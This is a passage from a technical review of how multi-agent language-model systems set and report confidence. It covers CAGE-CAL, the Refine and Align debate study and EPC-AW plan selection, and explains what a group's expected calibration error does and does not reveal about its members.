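Simple recalibration achieved most of the reduction in ECE and beat CAGE-CAL on MMLU-Pro. The remaining difference of 0.014 is small for benchmarks with only 100 test questions each. The gain in AUROC is more convincing, since recalibrating the vote share barely changes the ranking of answers.

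However, little of that gain came from the comparison with silent agents. A version that used only the graph of the actual run had an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the second graph raised it to 0.819. The improvement was also largest on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which mix many kinds of question. CAGE-CAL's inputs include a numerical summary of each answer's text and each agent's record on similar questions, so it may partly have learned which kinds of question the agents tend to get wrong. That would also help users, but it isn't evidence that the method detects false agreement.

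CAGE-CAL transferred well to new communication patterns. When Huang and colleagues trained it on four patterns and tested it on the fifth, its average ECE was 0.066. Under the same change, ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.158 for the strongest earlier method they tested, which uses features of the disagreement between agents.

Running every question through all five patterns and taking the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL confidence gave an accuracy of 67.2 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best single pattern on each benchmark and 65.0 percent for choosing by vote share. The gain of two points requires running the group of agents five times for each question.

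### Setting confidence after a debate

Agents can also revise their confidence during a debate, and the group's confidence can be based on the revised values. *Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan et al., AAAI 2026) tests this on questions about images. Four small models with different prompts first answer separately. Their answers become the starting positions for a new set of agents, all running on Phi-4-multimodal, with each answer assigned in proportion to how many of the first models gave it. The new agents argue for their positions, rate one another's arguments and answer again. The majority answer wins, and the group's confidence is the average confidence of the agents that support it, computed from token probabilities.

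This average ignores how many agents disagreed and whether they share errors. When three agents agree, each with confidence 0.8, the average is 0.8, which is right if their errors are identical but far too low if their errors are independent.

| | Radiology: accuracy, ECE | Science: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 47.0%, 0.232 | 67.2%, 0.335 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.4%, 0.375 | 71.0%, 0.398 |
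| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.0%, 0.295 | 69.7%, 0.302 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 58.0%, 0.134 | 76.0%, 0.574 |
| Group after debate | 65.7%, 0.146 | 72.8%, 0.270 |
| Group with calibration-trained members | 68.2%, 0.098 | 76.1%, 0.055 |

Pandey and colleagues emphasize the debating group's improvement over Gemma, which had the highest ECE on the radiology questions. The group did better than Gemma on both sets, but Phi-4 alone had a slightly lower ECE than the group on radiology. On each set, one member was also more accurate than the group. On the science questions, the group's ECE almost equals its error rate of 0.272, as it would if the group had been nearly certain of every answer.

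Training the first set of models to give better-calibrated confidence lowered the ECE more than the debate did. After this training, Gemma alone had an ECE of 0.058 on the science questions, and a debate among trained models lowered it only to 0.055. On radiology the debate helped more, reducing the ECE from 0.137 for Gemma alone to 0.098. But recalibrating the untrained group's confidence using labelled answers gave a lower ECE there, 0.041.

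### Disagreement about plans

Agents can also disagree about the plan, before there is any answer to score. An agent that looks for Curie's birthplace in a list of her publications may carry out every search correctly and still never find it. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls this epistemic miscalibration in planning, meaning that the planner is too confident that its plan can work, given what it knows. The paper's method, EPC-AW, looks for such plans by comparing the judgements of agents with different information.

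A planner, an executor and a diagnoser all run on the same model. The planner remembers steps that failed, the diagnoser remembers steps that worked, and the executor remembers both. In each round the planner proposes nine plans. Every agent *i* rates each plan *k* from 1 to 5, giving a score *e*ᵢ(*k*), and predicts how the other two would rate it, with an average of *ē*₋ᵢ(*k*). The system then picks the plan with the highest value of

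$$C(k) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[\log e_i(k) - \log \bar{e}_{-i}(k)\big]$$

The formula favours plans that the agents rate higher than they expect others to, although Wang and colleagues describe it as choosing plans whose ratings stay stable across agents. If all three agents rate a plan 5 and expect the others to rate it 5, its score is 0. If they rate a second plan 3 and expect the others to rate it 2, its score is 0.41, so it ranks above the first.

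When the selected plan is not the one the planner preferred, the diagnoser writes a short note on what may be wrong with the preferred plan. The planner keeps these notes, and they constrain its plans in later rounds.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a 2025 model, EPC-AW raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 36.5 to 46.3 percent. The notes seem to matter most. On the four benchmarks where Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, accuracy averaged 36.9 percent without the selection rule or the notes, 35.7 percent with only the rule, and 46.5 percent with both. Replacing the formula with a simple average of the three ratings gave 42.7 percent.

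These results support using disagreement to improve plans, but they aren't evidence of lower ECE, because the ratings are not probabilities and the main measure is task accuracy. All three agents run on the same model, so they may agree on a bad plan because of a gap in the model's knowledge.

### What the group's ECE says about its members

The ECE of a group's final answers measures the calibration of the confidence that users see, including the effect of shared errors. Suppose three agents are each 80% accurate and always make the same mistakes. If a coordinator assumes their errors are independent and reports a confidence of 0.985, the group's accuracy is still 0.80, so its ECE is 0.185. This gap shows that the reported confidence is too high, even if nobody has measured the correlation between the agents.

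A group of agents can have a low ECE even if its members are poorly calibrated. Suppose one agent always states 0.95 and another 0.65, and both always give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. Their average confidence is 0.80, so the group's ECE is zero, although each member's is 0.15. The errors would reappear if the developer removed one agent or passed only one agent's answer and confidence to a downstream agent. Recalibrating the group's final confidence would also leave the members' errors uncorrected.

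A high ECE for the group doesn't show that any member is miscalibrated either. The three agents at 0.8 were all perfectly calibrated, and the error came from how the coordinator combined their confidences. To find the source of the error, an evaluator has to measure each member's ECE and signed gap on the same questions, and how often the members fail together.

The group's ECE also does not show whether the additional agents are useful. Three copies of one agent that always agree, report 0.80 and are right 80% of the time have an ECE of zero, but they are no more accurate than one copy and cost three times as much to run. Comparing the group's accuracy and Brier score with those of its best member would show whether the group does better. On the radiology questions, Pandey and colleagues' debating group had half the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but was 3.3 points less accurate.
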